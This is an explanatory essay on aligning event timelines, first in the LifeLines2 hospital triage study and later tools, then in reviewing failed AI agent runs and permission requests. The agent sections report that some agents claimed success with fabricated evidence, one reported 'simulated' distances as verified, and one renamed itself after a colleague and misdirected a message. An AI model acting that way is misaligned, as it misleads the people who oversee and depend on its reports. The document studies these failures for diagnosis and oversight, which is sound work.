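Hospital staff also used LifeLines2 to check their own decisions. At the Washington Hospital Center, nurses believed that more and more patients who needed intensive care were being sent to intermediate care, which offers closer monitoring than a normal ward but less than an intensive care unit. If the nurses were right, the hospital would have to change its triage, the process of deciding how urgently patients need treatment and where they should go.

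A database of room transfers doesn't record whether a patient was sent to the wrong unit, so Wang and the hospital staff looked for a pattern that might reveal it. They called this pattern a "step-up", in which a patient went to intermediate care and then moved to intensive care within a day. A short limit makes sense because a patient who has to move after six hours may well have been too ill for intermediate care on arrival, while one who moves after a week has probably got worse since. Some patients get worse within hours of a correct decision, but they should make up roughly the same share of patients every year, and the nurses were worried about a trend.

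### Two exclusions

The finished search had nine steps. It took longer than counting everyone who reached intensive care within a day, but that count would have included two groups who didn't belong in it. The team found them when they looked at the aligned records. Some patients had spent time on a normal ward between intermediate and intensive care. Others had already been in intensive care before they came to intermediate care.

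Neither group is good evidence about triage. Somebody had judged the ward patients well enough to leave intermediate care, so the mistake, if there was one, was probably in that decision. For the patients who had come from intensive care and had to go back, the question is whether the intensive care unit moved them out too early. The table shows five invented patients, with their arrival in intermediate care at time zero.

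| Patient | Before zero | After zero | Step-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Emergency department | Intensive care at +9 hours | Yes |
| Q | Emergency department | Ward at +6 hours, intensive care at +20 hours | No, because of the ward stay |
| R | Intensive care | Intensive care at +14 hours | No, because of the earlier intensive care |
| S | Emergency department | Intensive care at +31 hours | No, because the move came too late |
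| T | Emergency department | Ward at +40 hours | No, because the patient never went to intensive care |

P, Q and R all reach intensive care within a day, so a histogram of intensive care arrivals would count them the same way. In the individual strips, Q has a ward triangle just after zero, and R has an intensive care triangle before zero. Someone scrolling through the strips could notice these cases without having anticipated them.

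The exclusions could easily change the hospital's decision. If 1,000 patients pass through intermediate care in a year, including 50 like P, 20 like Q and 30 like R, the crude rate is 10%, twice the 5% that remains after the exclusions. Suppose intensive care is crowded the next year and moves its patients out sooner, so there are 60 patients like R. The crude rate rises to 13%, while the rate with the exclusions stays at 5%. Using the crude rate, the hospital might change how it triages new arrivals when the real problem is that patients are leaving intensive care too early.

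The team then had to translate the exclusions into filters, but the sequence filter in LifeLines2 ignores the alignment. Suppose Q returns to intermediate care on day 4 and goes back to intensive care on day 6, without a ward stay in between. A filter for "intermediate care, no ward, intensive care" accepts the record because of this later pair of stays. An analyst who had applied the 24-hour limit as a separate step would count Q as a step-up, because Q also reached intensive care within 24 hours of the first stay. Each filter works correctly, but the two match different events. The analyst can see the mistake by reading the record, because the ward triangle is right beside zero.

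### More cases but a steady rate

The nurses had noticed a real rise in the number of step-ups, but the intermediate care unit had also grown. The share of its patients who were stepped up mostly stayed between 4 and 7%, and the hospital left its triage unchanged.

The nurses' impression is understandable, because staff on a shift see the transfers but not the rate. If a unit grows from 200 patients a quarter to 400 and 5% still need an urgent transfer, the number of transfers doubles from 10 to 20. Staff then deal with one every four or five days instead of about every nine.

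The decision was reasonable, though a steady rate is weaker reassurance than it may appear. When the numbers are this small, chance moves the rate around a good deal. With 200 patients and a true rate of 5%, the expected number of step-ups is 10 and the standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1.

About one in four such periods would have fewer than 7 or more than 13 step-ups, a rate below 3.5% or above 6.5%. Movement between 4% and 7% could therefore be due to chance alone, and a real increase from 4% to 6% could go unnoticed for several quarters.

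Growth can also hide a change in triage. Perhaps the 200 extra patients in the example were less ill than usual, and none needed intensive care. All 20 step-ups would then have come from the other 200 patients, whose rate would have doubled to 10% while the unit's overall rate stayed at 5%. The hospital could check this by comparing patients who were about equally ill on arrival, if it had recorded how ill they were.

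Records of room transfers also can't show whether a rate of 4 to 7% is acceptable. A hospital could bring the rate close to zero by sending almost everyone to intensive care, but it would soon run out of beds. To judge whether the existing rate is too high, doctors would have to read the notes of patients like P and decide whether anyone could have seen the danger at triage. LifeLines2 can give them a list of patients to start from.

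### What analysts did after aligning

Wang used his case studies, interviews with collaborators and the program's logs to describe how analysts work and to recommend features for future tools. The last column below shows the average number of times each operation was used per session, counting only those of his 426 logged sessions that included it.

| Operation | Share of sessions | Total uses | Uses per session that included it |
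|---|---|---|---|
| Align | 87% | 1,680 | 4.5 |
| Filter | 68% | 2,564 | 8.9 |
| Rank | 42% | 260 | 1.5 |

People used alignment in more sessions than filtering, but when they filtered, they did so about twice as often as they aligned records. The two shares add up to 155%, so at least 55% of sessions must have included both. These figures fit how analysts worked in the hospital studies. They picked a sentinel event, zoomed in on the period around it and tried a series of filters, choosing each new filter based on what they saw in the remaining records.

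The figures have other possible explanations, however. Nine filters in a session might mean the person was making steady progress, or that the first eight didn't do what they wanted. The totals also don't show the order of operations, so an analyst who filtered first and aligned at the end would produce the same numbers.

Filtering reduces the number of records to consider but leaves the question much the same. When analysts changed the alignment, they had usually moved on to a different question. The contrast dye team, for example, switched from aligning on the first dose to aligning on every dose when they wanted to know who had reacted to any of them.

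The sentinel event determines what "before" and "after" mean. Aligning the step-up records on arrival in intermediate care can show what happened to the patients whom triage sent there, while aligning them on arrival in intensive care shows where the intensive care patients came from. If 50 of 1,000 intermediate care patients step up, the answer to the nurses' question is 5%. If the intensive care unit took in 800 patients over the same period, those 50 make up 6.25% of its arrivals. Only the first percentage concerns triage, since the second could rise because the unit was admitting fewer patients from elsewhere.

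Analysts scrolled through individual records in every session, and Wang thought they wanted reassurance that the data were complete. The step-up study provides another reason, because somebody had to notice the ward stays before the team could filter them out. A histogram only summarizes the records that match the analyst's query. Reading individual records is slower, but it can reveal that the query included the wrong patients.

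Some of the scrolling was unavoidable, so the number of scrolls is poor evidence of how much people valued the details. The two exclusions are better evidence because they affected the result.

The logs and case studies support keeping alignment easy to reach and showing individual records beside any summary. They offer less support for ranking. The trouble with patient Q suggests adding a filter that can apply a time limit and an exclusion to the same pair of events. An analyst could then search directly for patients moved to intensive care within 24 hours of the aligned stay, with no ward stay in between.

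### Who was at the controls

Researchers often operated LifeLines2 themselves while physicians told them what to do. This saved the physicians time and let them explore the data without first learning the program, but it makes the logs hard to interpret. If a physician asks, "Which of these patients went to intensive care within a day?", a researcher who has spent years developing alignment will probably use it immediately, and the log will then contain an alignment that the physician didn't choose.

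The 87% figure therefore shows that alignment was useful for answering physicians' questions, at least when an expert used it. The figure isn't evidence that physicians would use alignment on their own, and two of the four medical professionals in the earlier sessions had been slow to do so.

The makers of LifeLines2 also wrote its evaluation. Wang based his favourable conclusion on the experts' enthusiasm, the changes in how they approached problems and their early successes. The University of Maryland project page also lists a report on using LifeLines2 to monitor quality of care, co-written by hospital staff including Phuong Ho, Mark Smith and David Roseman. Their involvement makes the medical details more likely to be right, but people who have put months into a project are not neutral judges of whether it was worthwhile.

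Nobody gave the nurses' question to a second team with a spreadsheet or an ordinary database query. Such a team could easily have calculated the final rate once somebody had defined a step-up. It might have taken longer to discover the exclusions, or missed them, but an experienced intensive care nurse might have mentioned both exclusions in the first meeting. The laboratory experiment measured how much time alignment saves on questions that are already defined, so it can't settle whether LifeLines2 made a difference in finding the exclusions.

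### What later tools kept

i2b2's *TimeAlign*, a plug-in from the Maryland laboratory, brought a version of LifeLines2 to the Harvard system whose search results Wang had worked with. It draws the histories of many patients on a zoomable timeline and keeps all three main operations. A researcher can align patients on their first heparin, rank them by their number of low platelet readings and keep only those who received heparin at least three times. The plug-in can also show how events are distributed over time and compare groups of patients.

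TimeAlign keeps alignment in its original form and shows that the design could work inside a system hospitals already had. It is weaker evidence that other people wanted the design because, according to i2b2, the plug-in grew out of Wang's dissertation project and Wang later joined the wider i2b2 team.

Other successors were designed to show more patients at once. LifeFlow, also from Maryland, still has a panel with one row of coloured triangles per record, but it adds an overview that merges records with the same sequence of events. If four patients all start in the emergency department, they form a single block in the overview. If two of them then go to intermediate care and two to a ward, the next step has two blocks. According to the University of Maryland manual, LifeFlow left out LifeLines2's temporal summary, but users could do some of the same work in the overview, such as selecting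 records by the time between two events, as a search for step-ups requires.

EventFlow, which followed LifeLines2, still lets users align, rank and filter, according to UM Ventures. Its interval events suit hospital stays better than the points in LifeLines2. A point can show when a patient arrived in intermediate care, but the reader has to use the next arrival elsewhere to infer when the patient left.

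*ParcoursVis* (Assor, Sereno and Fekete, 2025) extends EventFlow's overview to millions of patients. In the paper's tests, EventFlow remained responsive with up to about 20,000 patients. ParcoursVis processes patients in batches and updates the picture about every two seconds, so users can start exploring before the computer has finished. Its two main applications, both in France, cover treatments for enlarged prostates and 1.5 million visits to the emergency departments of 16 Paris hospitals.

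Each block in ParcoursVis represents all the patients who reached the same stage by the same route. A taller block means more patients, and a wider one means the stage lasted longer on average. Users can align the tree of blocks on an event such as prostate surgery to see what led up to it, or press a button to see what followed. In Assor and colleagues' example, about 60% of the patients who had surgery had received some other treatment first.

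ParcoursVis does have alignment, but it aligns a summary tree that has no separate row for each patient. The tree is good at showing which routes lead to surgery and how common they are, but less good at showing how the timing differs between patients. For example, if one patient spends 2 hours in a unit and another spends 46, their average is 24 hours, which is far from either stay. Users can click on the block to see a histogram of durations, but they first have to suspect that the average hides such differences.

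ParcoursVis can also hide rare routes. Assor and colleagues object to analysing a random sample of patients because it can lose unusual but important sequences, so ParcoursVis processes everyone. But before it sends the tree to the user's screen, it removes blocks with fewer patients than a set threshold, usually between 10 and 50. This keeps the display readable and fast, but it could hide a mistake that affected eight patients, which a patient safety investigator might be looking for.

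ParcoursVis saves a history of the user's filters, zooms and alignments, and the user can return to any earlier state or switch between two of them. This would have suited Wang's analysts very well. A new alignment often means a new question, and the history lets an analyst follow up a surprising result without losing track of the original question.

There is still little evidence about how doctors use such tools over months of ordinary work. Assor and Fekete (2025), in *Understanding Expert Exploration in EHR Visualization Tools*, explain that long case studies take a lot of physicians' time, and that many physicians lack access to the secure systems that hold the data. In a first, shorter study, five health professionals and a computer scientist completed basic tasks in ParcoursVis without major difficulty. Participants discovered that some short-stay rooms were occupied for much longer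 than hospital guidelines intended. This result is promising but goes less far than the step-up study, in which the hospital used the answer to make a decision.

Assor and Fekete then tried out a more ambitious study with two emergency physicians, one with more than 25 years of experience and the other with two years. The data covered 476,109 visits to three Paris hospitals. Both physicians found it hard to reach conclusions they could act on, partly because they had only just learned to use the program. The data also lacked information the physicians needed, such as how patients had arrived and whether they then went home or to another part of the hospital.

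The event labels were also a problem. The three hospitals used the same information system but didn't always use its zones in the same way, so Assor and Fekete plan to visit them to learn what happens in each zone. Even within one hospital, a patient in the "waiting area" could be waiting for any of several things. Aligning visits on arrival there would give the same time zero to a patient who hasn't yet seen a doctor and one who has had every test and is waiting for the results.

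## Agent runs aligned on the first error

A reviewer has to choose which step of an agent run is the first error, because logs don't mark it. The choice depends on what counts as an error.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to build a website inside a repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes. At step 2, the agent's command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled in the wrong folder, and it never checked again. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to record its work and got the message "not a git repository".

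If a reviewer aligns this run on the error message, the real mistake, at step 2, appears at −21, and 16 steps of apparently good work appear just to the left of zero. Aligning the run on step 2 instead moves that work to the right of zero, where it appears as a consequence of the mistake.

### Four candidates for time zero

| Candidate | Meaning | Step in the website run |
|---|---|---|
| First visible symptom | The first result or message that shows something is wrong | 23 |
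| Origin | The earliest deviation whose effects reached the final failure | 2 |
| Decisive error | The earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | 2 |
| Point of no return | The step after which the agent is unlikely to recover | 6 |

A symptom is the easiest to find because a program can search the log for error messages. The other three require judging what would have happened otherwise.

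The table's definition of a decisive error comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run would succeed once that action was replaced with a correct one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted accordingly. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends on how the later steps are adjusted after it is corrected. If every later action becomes correct, correcting the first mistake makes almost any run succeed, even if the agent repaired that mistake itself a moment later. If the agent carries on as it usually would, a run with two separate fatal mistakes may have no decisive error, because correcting one leaves the other. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found a second, independent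 fault whose effects also reached the failure in 34 of 95 failed runs.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues used their definition to build Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents trying to answer real-world questions. One carefully designed system produced 58 of the runs, and teams assembled by an algorithm produced the other 126. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. Nobody reran the agents with the mistake corrected, so each label depends on what the experts thought would have happened.

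### Restarting a run from each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, reran the agents. A prefix is the part of a run up to some step. Its value, *V*(*t*), is the probability that the agent will succeed if it carries on after step *t* with the steps it has left. The cost of step *t* is then

Δ(*t*) = *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*).

A failed run ends with a value of zero, so the costs of all its steps add up to the agent's chance of success at the start. The step with the largest cost is called *t*\*. To estimate it, Shen and colleagues did the following:

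1. They gave an agent 150 programming tasks, eight times each, with a limit of 100 steps. They took failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved between two and six times. On a task the agent almost never solves, no step can cost much.
2. They replayed each run's commands in a fresh copy of its environment and compared every result with the log. About a quarter of the runs didn't reproduce exactly, and they dropped those.
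3. They restarted the agent eight times from the beginning, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
4. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring restart points, they tried the steps in between to narrow down the fall. They then raised the number of restarts on both sides of the largest fall to 32.
5. For the point of no return, they looked for the earliest step at which they could be 95% confident that the agent's chance was below 15%. Twenty-four restarts without a success are enough for this.

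This produced curves for 47 failed runs, at an average of 331 restarts each. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 restarts from just after step 5 succeeded, compared with none of 32 from just after step 6. The action at step 6 was a harmless file search that a reviewer could easily overlook, but the agent made it because it had just misidentified the part of the program that needed fixing.

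The value of a prefix depends on the agent's habits. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction in nine runs out of ten, always fails when it does, and always succeeds when it doesn't. Its chance of success is 10% before it reads the instruction and zero after misreading it, so the mistake lowers the chance by 10 points. If the agent misread the instruction in only one run out of ten, the same mistake would lower it by 90 points. The method therefore gives most weight to unusual mistakes. That is sensible for deciding whether to restart a run, but a reviewer who wants to improve the agent may care more about habitual mistakes.

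It is also hard to locate *t*\*. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the right step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single fall accounted for half of the loss. The agent's chances fell over many steps in those runs, so choosing any one step as the zero point is somewhat arbitrary.

Shen and colleagues consider the point of no return more robust, but it isn't always final. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, they place it at step 76, yet all eight restarts from step 96 succeeded. Presumably the original run made progress between those steps that restarts from step 76 rarely made. The formal definition requires the agent's chance of success to stay low from the point of no return onwards, so the procedure seems to have missed the later rise.

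### Three runs of the same task

Shen and colleagues publish the estimated steps for every run, so readers can try different alignments. The table shows three failed attempts at seaborn-3069, a task from a statistical charting library. The first failure signal, *t*_sym, is the first error message or failed test after the agent edits the code.

| | Run s2 | Run s3 | Run s5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in the chance of success (*t*\*) | 14 | 2 | 62 |
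| First edit to the code | 44 | 59 | 29 |
| First failure signal (*t*_sym) | 56 | 82 | 30 |
| Point of no return | 91 | 30 | 62 |
| Failure signal, counted from *t*\* | +42 | +80 | −32 |
| First edit, counted from *t*\* | +30 | +57 | −33 |
| First edit, counted from the failure signal | −12 | −23 | −1 |

When the runs are aligned on *t*\*, the failure signal comes 42 steps after it in one run, 80 steps after it in another and 32 steps before it in the third. In run s5, the agent apparently saw an error message while it still had a reasonable chance of success, and that chance fell most later.

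With the failure signal, *t*_sym, at zero, the display looks much tidier, and all three runs have a code edit shortly before zero. An edit always comes before zero in this view because *t*_sym only counts signals after the first edit, but a reviewer might take the pattern as evidence that bad edits are what go wrong. With *t*\* at zero, the first edit comes after zero in two of the three runs. *t*\* falls at or before the first edit in 35 of all 47 runs, usually while the agent is still reading files and working out the problem.

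These numbers are rough. Only the *t*\* of run s2 has at least 32 restarts on both sides. All three runs hit the limit of 100 steps, and a restart from step 62 has only 38 steps left, so part of a late fall may come from having too few steps left. When Shen and colleagues gave restarts the full 100 steps in ten runs, the largest fall moved later in four of them.

### How far the labels agree

Restarts are expensive, so most reviewers will rely on a person or a language model to mark the first error. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to do this for the 47 failed runs, with ten successful runs mixed in. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer for 52 of the 57 runs, but they are closely related, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on 21. Each of the GPT-6 models also marked an error in eight of the ten successful runs, although the instructions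 defined an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, agreed on 15 of 30 failed runs.

The labels rarely matched the restart results. The team tested 95 of the steps the OpenAI models had marked, with at least 16 restarts on each side, and found no fall in the success rate at 64 of them. In the Matplotlib run, three models chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 chose step 49, where a test passed. The labels could still be right, because a habitual mistake can be real and barely lower the success rate. But a display aligned on the labels would mostly show what happens around the moment a wrong idea becomes visible in the text.

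How often people agree on the error step varies widely between studies. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students looked for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired, in runs averaging 156 steps. Two students picked the same step in 40.3% of comparisons, and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Annotators for *CUADebug* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, agreed on the exact step 85.8% of the time. Their instructions to confirm the final symptom and work backwards to the mistake that caused it may have helped.

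Some of the high figures probably overstate agreement. The three annotators of *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reached 91.2% on one set of tasks and 66.7% on a set of programming tasks, but the second figure excludes 24 of 110 runs on which no two annotators chose the same step. If it is an average over pairs of annotators, including those runs would lower it to about 52%. Zhao and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, their two annotators both worked from a draft annotation of each run written by Claude Opus 4.6, and people who correct the same draft will tend to agree.

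Using several models doesn't remove the problem. For *ReCast* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each marked the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. They all agreed on 766 runs, while 384 runs with no majority answer were passed to a person.

Random disagreement about which step is the first error blurs an aligned display. Suppose 100 runs all contain a misread file two steps before the true first error, but only 40 labels are exact and the rest are scattered over dozens of steps. The bar at −2 then shows about 40 misread files instead of 100, with the others spread thinly on either side, though a reviewer would probably still notice the peak. Systematic disagreement is worse. If one annotator marks the step where an agent forms a wrong belief and another marks the step where it acts on that belief, the same event appears as two peaks, and the reviewer may look for two causes.

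*SearchAuditor* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its annotators mark a critical step and a tolerance span around it. An aligned display could draw the span as a pale bar to show reviewers which runs have a well-defined zero point. The spans would also need checking, because only one annotator labelled each run.

Programs that find the step automatically are improving but still miss most of the time. In 2025, the best method tested by Zhang, Yin and colleagues found the human-labelled step in 14.2% of Who&When runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and measured 30.4 to 36.4% for five existing methods on the same dataset. On a separate set of longer runs from their own work, the same five methods found 2.8 to 13.2%, and a new method found 24.1%. Other models may do better, but no program can agree with the labels much more reliably than the annotators agree with each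 other.

### Where errors began in 95 failed runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to record the origin of the failure in each run, meaning the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Claude read every run in full and had to give a step number for each claim. There is no figure for how often a person would agree with its annotations.

| How the error began | Runs |
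|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| An invented fact, result or input | 25 |
| A misread or ignored observation | 10 |
| A faulty handover between agents | 8 |
| A fault in a tool or its interface | 7 |
| A defective task description | 4 |
| A fault in an outside system | 1 |

The inventions include placeholders. One agent gave a tool the text "YOUR\_GOOGLE\_MAPS\_API\_KEY" where a real key belonged, and the tool reported success.

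In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median origin of the error was 18% of the way through the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared these origins with the decisive steps that the human experts had marked. The two were the same step in 40 runs and at most one step apart in 52. The origin was earlier in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, and later in 11.

When the origin was earlier than the step the experts marked, that step usually acted on a wrong assumption already present in the agents' plan or list of facts. When the origin was later, the experts had usually marked a real error that the agents went on to repair, and a different error caused the failure. Under a strict reading of the definition, a repaired error shouldn't be decisive, so those labels may be mistakes.

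The agreement is less impressive because many of the runs are short, which makes the labelled step easier to guess. Runs by algorithm-built teams have a median of about ten steps, and a random guess finds the labelled step in 19% of them. Agreement within one step was 66% on these short runs but 45% on the long ones, where a reviewer needs the most help.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also found crashes that neither kind of label captures. In 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-designed system, the language model provider's content filter blocked a request and crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts had blamed an agent other than the one that crashed for 21 of the 25. If a reviewer aligned these runs on the experts' labels, the crash would appear to the right of zero and look like a consequence of an earlier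 error, such as a bad web search. Aligning them on the crash would at least separate the runs that ended this way from those that didn't.

### Steps, tokens or clock time

All of these distances are in steps, but logs define a step differently. Zhao and colleagues count each agent turn, including its reasoning and action, as one step, while Who&When counts each message. In one *LongRCA Bench* run, a single output by a travel-planning agent takes up steps 73 to 77 because it contains several tool calls. A gap of five steps in one log may therefore be a gap of one in another. Some logs also number their first step 0 and others 1, so a reviewer who combines them without adjusting the numbering will misplace zero by one step.

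Clock time avoids these problems, but a test that runs for 40 minutes would squeeze all the other events into a small part of the axis. Still, only clock time shows how long an agent waited for something, and only the original time stamps would show that an outside service had disrupted 30 runs at once.

Token counts are useful for questions about cost, or about whether an agent lost track of an instruction it read 100,000 tokens earlier. But they jump whenever a command prints a long file, even though the agent has made no decision.

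In some runs, no choice of axis shows which actions mattered. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run contains 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. A display would need to mark such changes separately.

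Expressing an error's position as a share of the run, as in the 18% figure, makes long and short runs look comparable, but in a failed run that share also depends on how long the agent keeps going after the error. An error at step 7 is a quarter of the way through a 28-step run, but it would be halfway through if the agent had given up at step 14.

Steps are probably the best default unit for runs recorded by the same software, because each step corresponds roughly to a decision. Reviewers could switch to clock time to study waiting, and to tokens to study memory or cost.

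### Precursors, delays and attempts at recovery

Once the runs are aligned at zero, the area to the left may show what tends to come before an error. In Shen and colleagues' runs, the agent was reading something at 81% of the *t*\* steps, but reads made up 75% of all steps. A display of precursors needs this kind of background rate beside it, because a column of "read" marks at zero would otherwise look striking.

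Reviewers can see how long errors stay hidden by looking to the right of zero. Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error, the point of no return and the first observable sign of trouble in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. The decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half the runs, and half had passed the point of no return by about step 12. Agents typically had fewer than five steps in which to recover, because the median gap between these two points within a run was only one step.

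Both figures can be correct. For example, three runs might have errors at steps 1, 7 and 30 and points of no return at steps 12, 8 and 31. The medians are 7 and 12, five steps apart, but the gaps within the runs are 11, 1 and 1. An aligned display shows the gap in each run directly, so it would prevent this misunderstanding. Zhao and colleagues' estimate that signs of trouble appear about ten steps after the error has the same weakness, since it also compares two medians. Some runs never showed a sign of trouble, so they count towards only one of those medians.

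Comparing delays across studies also requires care because the studies define "symptom" differently. Zhao and colleagues define it as the first observable sign. Wang, Wen and colleagues use the step at which the agents deliver the failing output or the run ends, so their delays cover much of the run, with a median of 67% of its length.

The interval between an error and its symptom may be the most useful part of the display. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the symptom appeared, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In one case, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. If reviewers marked the contradicting evidence in each run, they could see whether it usually appears early enough for a warning to be useful.

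Attempts at recovery would show up as strings of repairs and tests after zero. Zhao and colleagues found that 24% of failed runs mainly kept trying to repair the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps after the point of no return. Another 15% mainly claimed success with fabricated evidence. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, partly because a successful attempt stops when it works, while a failed one can continue until the run ends. The runs came from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer agents may behave differently.

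### What to do with runs that have no error

To find out whether a precursor leads to failure, a reviewer also needs successful runs. Those with no error to align on drop out of the display, but in Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of the 610 successful runs recovered from at least one error. Aligning these on the error they recovered from, beside failed runs aligned on theirs, would show what agents do differently afterwards. Agents responded to at least one sign of an error before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs.

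The other 29%, roughly 177 runs, have no error to align on. A reviewer could assign them a zero point from a failed run at the same task, as the study of heart attack patients did when it counted from the same day for people who never took the drug. If the failed run went wrong at step 7, step 7 of the error-free run would become its zero, provided the run lasted that long. Suppose the agent skipped the project's documentation in the five steps before the error in 60% of failed runs. If the same is true of 60% of error-free runs in the five steps before their assigned zero, skipping the documentation probably isn't what went wrong. The weakness of this method is that two agents can be doing quite different things at step 7.

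Restarts provide a much closer match. In the Matplotlib run, nine restarts from just after step 5 succeeded. Their first five steps are identical to the failed run's, character for character, and they differ only from step 6. That makes step 6 a natural zero for all ten runs, and a reviewer could read down the column to see what the nine restarts did instead. This works only when somebody can rebuild the agent's environment exactly, which rules out most runs that sent an email, changed a live database or dealt with a person.

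## Agent runs aligned on a permission request

When a coding agent stops to ask whether it may run a command, the software logs the request, so two reviewers looking for the first request in a run should find the same step without having to judge where it is. But a run may contain 60 requests, and the reviewer then has to choose which one to align on. Runs with no requests drop out of the display.

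Whether an agent asks for permission depends on the limits set for it. Many coding agents work in a sandbox, which restricts their access to files and the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, explains that Codex needs approval to run a command with wider access than the sandbox allows, to make a blocked network request or to edit files outside the permitted folders. Routine actions inside the sandbox don't trigger a request. A request therefore shows that the agent reached one of these limits, which may happen in a good run.

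### What the log entry should hold

| Information | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The full action proposed | What the approval or refusal covered |
| What the person was shown | Whether the person could have judged the action |
| The answer, and who or what gave it | Whether a person decided or a rule did |
| The times of the request and the answer | How long the agent waited |

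Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can log most of this. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, it logs each decision about a tool call with the tool's name, the answer and the answer's source, such as a one-time "yes", a "yes, and don't ask again", a "no" or a rule in the settings. A separate entry records the waiting time. Claude Code leaves out the text of commands unless somebody turns it on, so by default a reviewer can see that a person refused a command but not which one. The decision entry also has no field for the prompt as it appeared on the screen.

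That last omission matters because prompts can be hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found uninformative prompts in 31 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. One of these prompts showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Someone who saw only the command and the word "accept" in a log would probably think the person knew what they were approving.

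Reviewers also need to check which entries they are aligning on. The decisions Claude Code logs include some that a rule made without asking anyone, so the first decision in a run may not be the first request to a person. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code also logged some prompts that failed for technical reasons as refusals by the user. Codex logs a similar event, which records whether the user or the configuration decided, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). In March 2026, a code change by gabec-openai (2026), *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*, gave approvals by an automatic reviewer their own label, so older Codex logs may not separate them from other approvals.

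In Cowork, another Anthropic agent, the counter that numbers events restarts when a session resumes after a break, so request 12 may have happened after request 80. Anthropic recommends sorting events by timestamp and using the counter only to break ties.

Security staff already use approval records to investigate single runs. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an AI program that responds to alerts about unusual Codex activity. It reads the original request, tool calls, approval decisions and results, then passes its analysis to the security team. This shows that the records help explain a single incident, but not that aligning many runs would help further.

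### How often agents ask and people approve

Users approve almost all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97% in August 2026. The samples may differ, so the two figures don't establish a trend. Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval.

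With a refusal rate of 3%, a reviewer needs many runs to find enough refusals to align. If every request had the same independent chance of refusal, the probability that a run with ten requests contained at least one would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

Refusals probably cluster in runs that are going badly, in which case even fewer runs would contain one.

An approval is also weak evidence that anybody checked the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

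In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so people at work may do better. The decline still suggests that the first request in a run isn't typical of later ones, because the person answering it is probably paying more attention.

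How often an agent asks for permission depends heavily on the approval system. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. It proposed the same 18 actions to each person. Seven of the actions went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Approval system | Requests per person | Approval of requests beyond the task |
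|---|---|---|
| A person decides every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| The person writes standing rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and mostly chose "ask". Their approval rate is not fully comparable with the others because they saw only the requests their own rules sent them. But mixing runs from the three systems would combine requests that people treated differently.

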